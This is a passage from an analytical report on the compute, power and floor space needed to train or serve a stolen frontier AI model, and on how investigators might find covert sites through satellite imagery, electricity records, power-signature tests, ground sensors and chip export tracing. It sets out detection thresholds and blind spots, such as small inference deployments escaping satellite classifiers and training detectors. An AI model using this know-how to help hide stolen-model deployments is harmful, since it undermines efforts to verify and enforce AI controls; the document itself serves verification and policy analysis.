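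Each run would have needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. The smaller of DeepSeek's two models would have taken six to eight weeks to train, and the other models two to three months. MiniMax-M3 would have needed an estimated 500 to 600 chips, and Kimi K3, the successor to the Kimi models discussed earlier, 2,000 to 3,000. Including cooling, 500 chips draw a little over 1 MW and 3,000 draw nearly 9 MW. By the best estimates, all five runs would therefore have been the size of a medium deployment.

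The table compares these runs with some of the uses estimated earlier. "Larger model" means one that takes five times as much computation to run as Kimi K2.6. The power figures for the Chinese runs are based on the draw per chip in a GB200 rack, although some of the companies seem to have used other Blackwell servers.

| Activity | GB200 racks | Chips | Facility power, MW | Floor space, m² | Duration |
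| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving 20 people, Kimi-sized model | 1 | 72 | 0.2 | 3 | As long as the use lasts |
| Serving 1,000 researchers, medium context, larger model | 19 | 1,400 | 3.4 to 4.0 | 60 | As long as the use lasts |
| Serving 1,000 researchers, long context, larger model | 220 | 16,000 | 40 to 46 | 660 | As long as the use lasts |
| Agents for 10 million workers, medium context, larger model | 4,600 | 330,000 | 830 to 970 | 14,000 | As long as the use lasts |
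| Training a recent Chinese model | 7 to 42 | 500 to 3,000 | 1.3 to 8.8 | 20 to 130 | 2 to 3 months |
| Training with 10²⁶ operations | 92 | 6,600 | 17 to 19 | 280 | 100 days |
| Training Grok 4 | 460 | 33,000 | 83 to 97 | 1,400 | 100 days |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 920 | 66,000 | 170 to 190 | 2,800 | 100 days |

An analyst who finds an unexplained site of 3 or 4 MW can't tell from its size whether someone is training a model there or serving a stolen one to a thousand researchers. An ordinary company running an open model could also use a site of that size.

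Unemployment Labs checked the method behind its Chinese figures on DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This is good support for the method, but it is only one case, and the new estimates have wide ranges of 1,000 to 8,000 chips for Kimi K3 and 200 to 2,000 for MiniMax-M3. The estimates also assume, with supporting evidence but no proof, that each company trained its model on the type of chip that created the initial weights. At the upper end of its range, the Kimi K3 run would have needed 20 to 23 MW with cooling and would count as large.

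These runs do not fully substitute for theft, because open models still lag the closed frontier and a state that trained its own model at this scale would probably have a weaker one than it could steal. Theft would also save money. Unemployment Labs uses a price of roughly $70,000 per chip, taken from a report on Blackwell chips bound for Malaysia. At that price, the chips would cost about $5 million for one rack, $150 million to $200 million for the largest of the Chinese clusters, and about $2.3 billion for 460 racks.

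The smaller runs weaken the assumption, common in proposals for AI treaties, that dangerous training needs clusters too large to hide. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. That seems right for agreements that cover only the biggest sites, and such agreements would be even less useful against a stolen model. But training may still be easier to find than a small team's use of a model, since a cluster of 2,500 chips is about 35 times the size of one rack.

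### Serving the public

A developer trains a model once but has to serve it for as long as customers want it, and the computing power this takes grows with the number of customers. The largest AI companies therefore use about as much computing power for serving as for all their research and training.

OpenAI, the best-documented company, reported 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks about half of OpenAI's spending on computing power that year went to research and development, including training. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, cites an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's computing power. That share of the end-of-2025 capacity would be about 770,000 H100-equivalents, nine times as many as repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would require.

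Outsiders know less about the other companies. Epoch AI's central estimates for the same date are 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and about 1 million for Meta's AI lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. These totals combine research, training and serving, and the split differs between companies. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 went to research and training.

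DeepSeek shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its serving fleet in early 2025 was nearly as large as the cluster that had trained V3. If training took two to three months, serving at that rate would have used as many chip-days as training within about three and a half months.

A thief who wanted to serve millions of people would gain little from skipping the training run. Agents for 10 million workers would need ten times as many racks as repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days, and those racks would have to keep running for as long as the agents were in use. Serving takes little hardware only when there are few users, as in an intelligence unit or a weapons programme.

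### The experiments that come before a final run

The table counts only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before it, a developer tries out ideas at smaller scales, generates training data with other models, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing power for research and development went to final runs:

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing, in dollars | Share spent on final runs |
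| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 million | 22.6% |

On these figures, developing a model takes between four and ten times as much computing as its final run. The thief avoids all of it, so the theft is worth much more than a comparison with the final run suggests, particularly to a state that has the chips for one run but not for a year of failed experiments.

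The estimates are very uncertain. Denain and Wu could only guess at the training cost of MiniMax's video model, and without that model MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the difference in operations performed is probably smaller.

A company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's looks much like OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If followers can skip most of the experiments, stealing a model saves them less than it would save a newcomer.

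Unlike the final run, the experiments don't need one big cluster at one time, so they add less to the largest site than to the total number of chips a programme must buy. A state building its own frontier model would therefore leave a detector more purchases to trace than the size of its final run implies, while a thief serving a small team would leave hardly any.

### Linked chips and separate racks

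Training and serving also differ in how the chips have to work together. In a large training run, each chip processes part of a batch of text and works out how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results and update the weights before they begin the next batch, so a slow link holds up the whole cluster. Epoch AI notes that communication takes up more of the time as the number of chips grows, leaving more of them waiting for data. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but this requires very fast connections between the sites or methods that exchange results less often, so putting the chips in one place is usually easier.

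Serving, unlike training, does not require racks to exchange data, as long as each holds a complete copy of the model. Only the chips that share one copy need close links, and even a very large model fits in a single rack. Twenty racks would therefore do about as much work in twenty buildings as in one, provided each rack had enough users to fill its batches.

This limits what a detector can conclude from the totals in the table. The 19 racks for a thousand researchers need 3.4 to 4.0 MW in total, but the power could be spread over many sites that each draw about 0.2 MW. Every site would count as small, even though the whole deployment is medium. Finding one site would not reveal the rest, although it might lead an investigator to a buyer or organisation that connects them.

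Serving gives detectors more time than training does. A 100-day training run may be over before anyone has bought and compared the images or records that would reveal it. Serving goes on for as long as people use the model, and each further month gives analysts new records and staff more chances to talk. Serving can also match training in total rack-time. A thousand researchers running a Kimi-sized model at long context would need 44 racks, which in just under three years would use as much rack-time as a 100-day repeat of Grok 4's training. The larger model would need 220 racks, which would reach the same total in seven months.

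However, the thief may not need the model for that long, because an open model will probably match it soon. Investigators probably have months rather than years to find a site in time to prevent much harm. Finding it later could still help establish who was behind the theft.

### How better chips shrink the footprint

The power needed for a given use depends heavily on the chips. The thousand researchers with a Kimi-sized model at long context need about 8,000 H100-equivalents. Here is the power that 8,000 would draw on different chips, with overheads of 20 to 40% for cooling:

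| Chips | IT power, MW | Facility power, MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 17 | 20 to 24 |
| Nvidia H100 | 12 | 14 to 16 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 11 | 13 to 15 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 6.6 | 8 to 9 |
| Nvidia Rubin, on Nvidia's figures | 1.2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |

The Huawei row uses the ratio of capacity to power at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch AI estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. That site has about 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but 5 to 6% of its computing capacity. A thief limited to such chips would need a large deployment for work that fits in a medium one on GB200s. Even when export controls don't stop the project, they therefore help a detector by pushing it towards hardware that draws more power for the same work. The detector benefits less when the thief runs agents that reread cached text, because these need mainly memory bandwidth.

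The Rubin row uses Nvidia's claim that its newest chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, a manufacturer's headline figure that is best read as an upper limit. The long-run trend is slower, with efficiency doubling about every two years according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that pace, the 8 to 9 MW in the GB200 row would fall to about 4 MW in two years. If Nvidia's claim holds for this work and good caching cuts the 44 racks to 12, the whole team would need about half a megawatt on Rubin chips, which is a small deployment.

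Power and 8-bit speed may understate the improvement for agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an analysis that also considers memory and the links between chips. It found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent installed today can therefore serve nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as one installed a year earlier.

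Better chips also reduce the power needed for a training run of a given size, but developers have used them to train with more computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even with efficiency improving by 40% a year, the power needed for these runs would rise about 3.6-fold annually if their length stayed the same. Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt that this growth is continuing across the industry.

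A small team has no similar reason to increase its use if its task stays the same. Twenty people looking for software flaws with the same stolen model would need less power with each new generation of chips. A research programme's power needs might not fall, because its staff can always find more work for agents. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents roughly quadrupled between August and October 2026, far faster than any chip improved.

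## Looking for the site with satellites, power records and ground sensors

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, so an analyst with a good image can estimate how much power a large site uses. This works much less well below about 10 MW, because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets. Many of the deployments a thief might want fall in that range.

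### From fans to megawatts to chips

Epoch AI's analysts look for three features around a building. Cooling units appear as rectangles with fans on top, backup generators as plain rectangles in a row along the walls, and a substation as a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three. Images at 50 centimetres per pixel are sharp enough to recognise such features, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but counting the fans on each unit requires about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer.

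Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units, and note the number and diameter of the fans on each.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using formulas fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power.
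4. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other computing equipment.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's formula gives the towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry rule of thumb is that every three gallons per minute carry away about 4.4 kW of heat, so the listed flow implies 212 MW.

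Few sites can be checked this neatly. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had tuned its model on those same figures, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate.

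Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Counting fans can also miss a large site entirely. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

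The last step, from power to chips, is often the least certain. Outsiders seldom know which chips are inside, so Epoch AI assumes that a company installs what it was buying three months earlier. For a secret site, an analyst would not know whose purchases to look up. Ten megawatts of IT power would run about 4,800 of the chips in GB200 racks, equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. The same 10 MW at Huawei's Horinger site would support only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. An analyst who confused the two would be off by a factor of 2.5, more than the error in most of the power estimates.

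Images can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured smears that turning fans leave in a satellite image and for water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026, vapour was visible over one building but not over the one next to it, which already had cooling towers but still had a crane above it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site from 42 to 87 MW.

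The Horinger images are also relevant to whether satellites can show that a site holds AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought satellites were unlikely to tell AI data centres from ordinary ones. At Horinger, two of the three zones have the cooling capacity Epoch AI expects for AI work, but the third does not. This is useful evidence for a campus of this size, though Epoch AI already knew that Huawei was building an AI site there.

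### Knowing where to look

All of these steps start from an address, and Epoch AI usually gets one from the news, company announcements or permits. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed what they had found by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. While searching for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

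This approach has worked well for big, openly built sites. Epoch AI's directory covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites, and it has since reached 46%. The 2025 figure was therefore low more because a small group had not yet studied many sites than because of limits on what satellites can show.

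But a detector can learn little about secret sites from this rise. The 99 sites now in the directory have an average capacity of about 206 MW (20.4 GW in total), some 50 times the power of the 19 racks that might serve a thousand researchers.

The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding a data centre whose location is unknown, since even very large ones can look too generic to recognise. It puts the price of commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so a single pass at the lowest price would cost some $144 million. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would not pay that, but it would still have to sort through the same number of buildings.

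An analyst has the best chance of spotting a data centre while it is being built. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show land clearing and new buildings, and sharper images of the foundations can show where the rows of racks will go. Satellite images can also expose false claims about a project's progress. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. However, a small deployment may involve no construction, because a few racks fit in an existing building.

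### What smaller sites look like from above

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what would be visible at three sizes, using manufacturers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat. It removes the heat with tall cooling towers on the ground or with large water-cooled chillers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. The site needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

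Designs for a 1 MW site, enough for about 1,000 H100-equivalents, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, each with a cooling capacity of a few hundred tons. A ton of refrigeration is about 3.5 kW, so one 300-ton chiller could cool the whole site. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same machines.

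A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has outdoor units like those of an ordinary air-conditioning system. Nothing outside distinguishes it from many other buildings.

| Site | Heat | Cooling equipment outside | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² and 43% of larger ones |
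| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

The middle row is less promising than the percentages make it look. Only 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, but the United States has millions of these buildings, so that still leaves a very large number of candidates.

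A site's cooling equipment depends on how much heat its chips produce, not on their computing capacity, so the drop at 10 MW will not always correspond to 10,000 H100-equivalents. The same capacity might need no cooling towers with Nvidia's Rubin chips, while with Huawei's chips it would need more towers than with H100s and be easier to spot.

Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across, from the side as well as from above. These photographs help an analyst identify equipment that is unclear in a satellite image, but they don't help when the same equipment is common in other buildings, such as hotels. Flights also need access to the airspace, which a hostile state can refuse.

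### A small test on known data centres

The best direct evidence for a drop in detection near 10 MW is Joshua Clymer's 2025 test, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Clymer built a classifier, a program that labels sites as data centres or other buildings. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible to the program. If it recognised half of them, it would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 MW, and the sample had nothing between that and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. The 19 racks for a thousand researchers, at 3.4 to 4.0 MW, fall within it.

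The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it is based on. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in eight on average would still have about a 7% chance of finding them all. The score also doesn't measure how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

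Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. Sharper images, which intelligence agencies may have, would probably lower the threshold somewhat, since an analyst could learn more from each chiller and pipe. At 100 H100-equivalents, sharper images would not be enough, and a classified sensor would have to measure something other than the building's appearance.

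### Steady loads in the electricity records

Investigators can also search utilities' records for a data centre's pattern of power use, which doesn't depend on what the building looks like. Data centres tend to draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power when they are empty.

Other customers also have steady loads. At 10 MW, they include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Cryptocurrency mines, which run computers around the clock, are another example. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. At 1 MW, the list also includes hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100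 kW, it includes ordinary mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions.

Even a search limited to data centres would produce a long list. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW and, with 70% confidence, 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. The number above 1 MW must lie between the two. Pilz and Heim warned that their count above 10 MW was probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

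A count of Chinese data centres supports that warning. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China in 2023, nearly half of Pilz and Heim's upper estimate for the whole world. The comparison is rough because the Chinese categories may not match the 10 MW threshold, and companies have built many more sites since then.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, is more optimistic about finding sites by their electricity use. It argues that satellites can easily spot the power lines of large users, that governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, and that inspectors could visit any site with unusually high consumption. This is plausible for countries that have signed the treaty and for sites of tens of megawatts. A load of 1 MW is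 not unusual, so it would give inspectors no reason to visit.

Investigators also need access to the power records. Police looking for a criminal group in a friendly country could probably get them from the utility, but a state that had stolen the model would be very unlikely to let foreign investigators see its utilities' data. Even records from a data centre's landlord may be too coarse. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies renting out data-centre space often have little information about the power use of individual racks or servers.

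Sites that generate their own power leave no load in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on-site generation to become less conspicuous as governments encourage data centres to supply their own power. At large sites, though, the generating equipment is itself a clue. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15. A site of less than a megawatt would need far less equipment, and many ordinary buildings have their own generators.

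Electricity records and images fail for different reasons, so together they narrow the search more than either alone. A plain warehouse with a constant 4 MW load deserves a closer look, though neither fact would mean much by itself.

### Whether serving looks different from training

Searching for steady electrical loads is better suited to finding training than inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems AI causes, describes training as similar to steady industrial demand when measured hour by hour. Demand from inference follows users' daily and weekly patterns. According to the review, idle chips still draw 20 to 25% of their maximum power.

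A stolen model could produce either a daily rhythm or a nearly flat load. If a thousand researchers in one time zone used it only during office hours, the load might fall towards a quarter of its peak every night and look much like a large office's. An analyst searching for constant loads would miss it. If the researchers left agents working overnight, the load would stay nearly flat, so a flat load doesn't show that someone is training a model.

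Training and inference also differ in how closely the chips' peaks in power use coincide. Vercellino and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which a training cluster's power peaked within about 3% of its limit, because all the chips worked hard at the same moments, while an inference cluster stayed about 21% below its limit. An outsider would need to know a cluster's limit to use this difference, and an estimate from counting fans is far too rough.

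Training and inference differ most clearly in how their power use changes over seconds. In training, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so power rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) treats these swings as a possible threat to grid stability, and suggests that inference causes smaller ones because fewer servers work in step.

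*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the cycle to detect training. In the paper's simulated training runs, the cycle repeats between about 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and the rate drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down. A search for a single fixed frequency loses the signal once it drifts, so the test uses a method from sonar that follows the most likely path of a changing frequency. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the test detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the simulated operators tried to disguise their training, it detected at least 87% of runs over a full day.

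The test can't identify someone serving a stolen model, because it treats inference as innocent. Serving software adds and drops requests at every step, so the length of a step keeps changing and no steady rhythm appears. Fluctuations from racks that work independently also partly cancel out, so a larger deployment has a smoother load relative to its size. Sixteen racks draw 16 times as much power as one, but their combined fluctuations are only about four times as large.

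A clear training rhythm could still help a detector by suggesting that a suspected site is doing something else. But other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the test, and Kimpson and colleagues tried it only on simulated data. They had to invent the inference signal because the model of power use they adopted covered only training. A utility's billing meter typically records use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is too infrequent to capture the cycle. The test therefore needs a suitable meter at the site, which requires either the operator's consent or secret access.

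An inspector inside the building could learn more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. Detecting inference at an undeclared site would be strong grounds for more questions, although it would not show whose model was running.

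### Heat, sound and vibration

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may stand out in thermal images because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. Until recently, thermal images from satellites were too coarse to use on single buildings. Those from Landsat-8, an American satellite, have pixels about 100 metres across. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data centre in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres and pointed out the cooling systems and substations. It launched a satellite with that resolution in March 2026.

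The Texas site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company and is one of the largest data centres in the United States. The image therefore shows that a thermal satellite can detect when a huge, known site is running, but not that it can find a small site or distinguish AI chips from bitcoin machines.

Sunlight may hide the heat of a small site in daytime thermal images. At noon on a clear day, the sun delivers up to about 1 kW per square metre, so a roof of 2,000 square metres receives up to 2 MW. By this rough comparison, a site giving off 10 MW should stand out, but a single rack at 0.2 MW may not. Night images avoid this problem, but they also show heat from other buildings that operate overnight, such as hospitals and bakeries. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones, mainly to establish when a site it already knows about has started operating.

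Ground sensors can pick up the noise of fans and compressors, the vibrations these send through the soil, and the electromagnetic emissions of the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm an existing suspicion about a building, because someone has to place them close to it. They do not estimate the smallest site the sensors could detect, and published figures for data centres on land are scarce.

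A transformer's hum fades quickly with distance. An industry table lists 60 to 61 decibels, about as loud as a conversation, for a transformer large enough to supply a site of 1 to 2 MW. If that is the level at one metre, it falls to about 20 decibels at 100 metres in open air, which is quieter than a whisper. Fans and chillers are usually louder, but they sound the same on a data centre as on a hotel. A microphone could therefore help to show that a supposedly empty building is in use, but it would be much less help in showing what the building is used for.

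Baker and colleagues expect ground sensors and satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to be most useful when inspectors can visit the sites that look suspicious.

### Underwater and underground sites

Companies have already put computers on the seabed in sealed steel capsules cooled by seawater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. It assumes the site would draw 150 to 200 MW and have 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

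They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Fixing many of the faults in such clusters requires someone to unplug and clean a connection by hand, which would be nearly impossible in a sealed capsule on the seabed.

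According to Teague and colleagues, currents in most coastal waters would dilute the heat until the change in surface temperature was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Thermal satellites would therefore probably detect only a site in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but they would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so confirming a find would probably take a sonar survey of the seabed.

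The best chance to find the site comes during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the necessary size. Most carry transponders that report their position, and analysts can use radar satellites to look for ships that have switched theirs off. Analysts can also watch the shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. The study assumes there are 20 to 30 such shipyards worldwide.

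These results don't apply directly to a stolen model, because serving a small team would take one capsule rather than a hundred. Microsoft's second test capsule, which spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, drew 240 kW, slightly more than one GB200 rack needs. Repairs would matter less, since a fault in one rack does not stop the others. The sound would also be fainter. For a single 2 MW capsule, the study's formulas give a detection range between 160 metres and 3 km.

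Even so, someone looking for a stolen model has little reason to start at sea. Teague and colleagues judge that ordinary industrial buildings and underground sites are both more likely places to hide computers, and that argument is even stronger for a few racks, which are already hard to spot on land.

Building underground hides a site from satellites, but the site still needs power and has to release its heat at the surface. A site of 10 MW or more would probably need sizeable cooling equipment or vents above ground. Digging also takes time and leaves excavated earth, and Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have several ways to detect underground construction. An old mine may need little new digging, however, and Teague and colleagues point out that work there can look like ordinary mining. Koopmanschap and Barten consider seismic sensors especially useful in such cases because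 they can detect machinery hidden from cameras. The sensors have to be near the site to do this.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that most sites above 10 MW are detectable, assuming nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out that an operator who did try could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

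## Tracing the chips through trade records and export controls

A few racks of AI chips can sit in an ordinary building without drawing attention, but somebody had to make, sell and ship them. Production is easy to watch because so few companies are involved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They conclude that governments could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, even if a buyer wants only a few.

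No government tracks every advanced AI chip today. Enforcers rely on sales records, customs data and occasional site visits. These have exposed some very large smuggling schemes, but usually long after the chips had moved. A small team running a stolen model needs so few chips that its purchases would be hard to notice, and a thief who already owns enough chips has no new purchase to trace.

### What an enforcer can see

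The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of restricted chips. A licence application lists the buyer, the destination and the intended use. BIS can also ask manufacturers for sales records, as it did in May 2025 when it asked Nvidia about sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Chips are harder to trace when they pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, because each may know only the next buyer.

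Customs data cover far more buyers but in much less detail. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia was becoming a data-centre hub, so nobody could tell from the totals how much of the equipment stayed there. A single rack, at about $5 million, would be 0.3% of the March 2025 total.

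Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese records of the same trade and found a gap consistent with over $3 billion of chips. Part of such a gap can come from differences in how customs services classify and value goods, and the gap doesn't identify a buyer. At $70,000 a chip, $3 billion would pay for about 600 racks, far more than most covert deployments would need.

Public procurement notices can reveal much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The 56 chips would not fill one rack, so tracing can sometimes work at the scale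 of a small deployment. But these buyers left public contract records, which a secret programme is much less likely to do.

End-use checks compare the paperwork with the equipment and are most useful when inspectors count everything. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but investigators can ask where those chips are.

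A check also goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises a report that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested servers in Southeast Asia, and that dealers then dismantled them and took them to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence that such "phantom data centers" existed.

Chips that reported their location would give enforcers a continuous check. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Decoder cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing a location feature for Blackwell and later chips. Such a feature can't locate older chips that lack it, and when a chip stops replying,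 the enforcer learns only that it needs inspecting. Location checks also wouldn't detect a stolen model running on chips that are where they should be.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States allows some AI chip sales to China under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms in January. Under the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

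No official count of the chips licensed or shipped under this policy in 2026 appears to be public. Epoch AI wrote in April that the controls had loosened on paper but that the effect on legal shipments was uncertain. A licensed sale at least identifies a buyer, who has a duty to know who uses the chips, but customer checks don't establish which model those users run.

A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

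The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or slightly more than four GB200 racks. A thousand researchers might need 19 racks, which is well above the threshold. A team of 20 could work with a single rack and stay well below it, but if the model took five times as much compute to run, the team would be roughly at the limit.

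The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. This should give enforcers better records in the countries they worry about most. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government had already pressed Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance US chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

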